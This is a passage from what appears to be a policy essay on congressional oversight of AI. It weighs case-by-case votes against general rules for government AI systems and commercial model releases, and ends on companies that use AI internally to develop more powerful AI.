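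The case for a specific vote is that rules written in advance cannot anticipate the gravest decisions. This is O'Keefe's main reason for wanting Congress to judge each high-risk government system. Giroti wants Congress to approve the riskiest arms sales partly for another reason, that Americans lose trust in decisions the government excludes them from. Both proposals also correct the weakness in the arms-sale rule, which lets a president with 34 loyal senators defeat a resolution of disapproval. Under either proposal, the president would need a majority in both chambers to win approval.

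These arguments conflict less than they appear to because they fit different cases. General rules suit commercial releases, since a vote on each model would take up too much of Congress's time and invite a free-speech lawsuit. Case-by-case votes suit the government's own use of AI, since a general rule would rely on the executive branch to police itself.

The hardest case would be a company using AI internally to develop more powerful AI with hardly any human involvement. Legally this is private business, but the consequences could be as serious as those of any government system. If Congress thought this required its consent, it could ban the practice and pass a statute for each exception. Such a law might face fewer legal obstacles than a vote on a product launch, because a company that keeps a model in-house isn't publishing anything.
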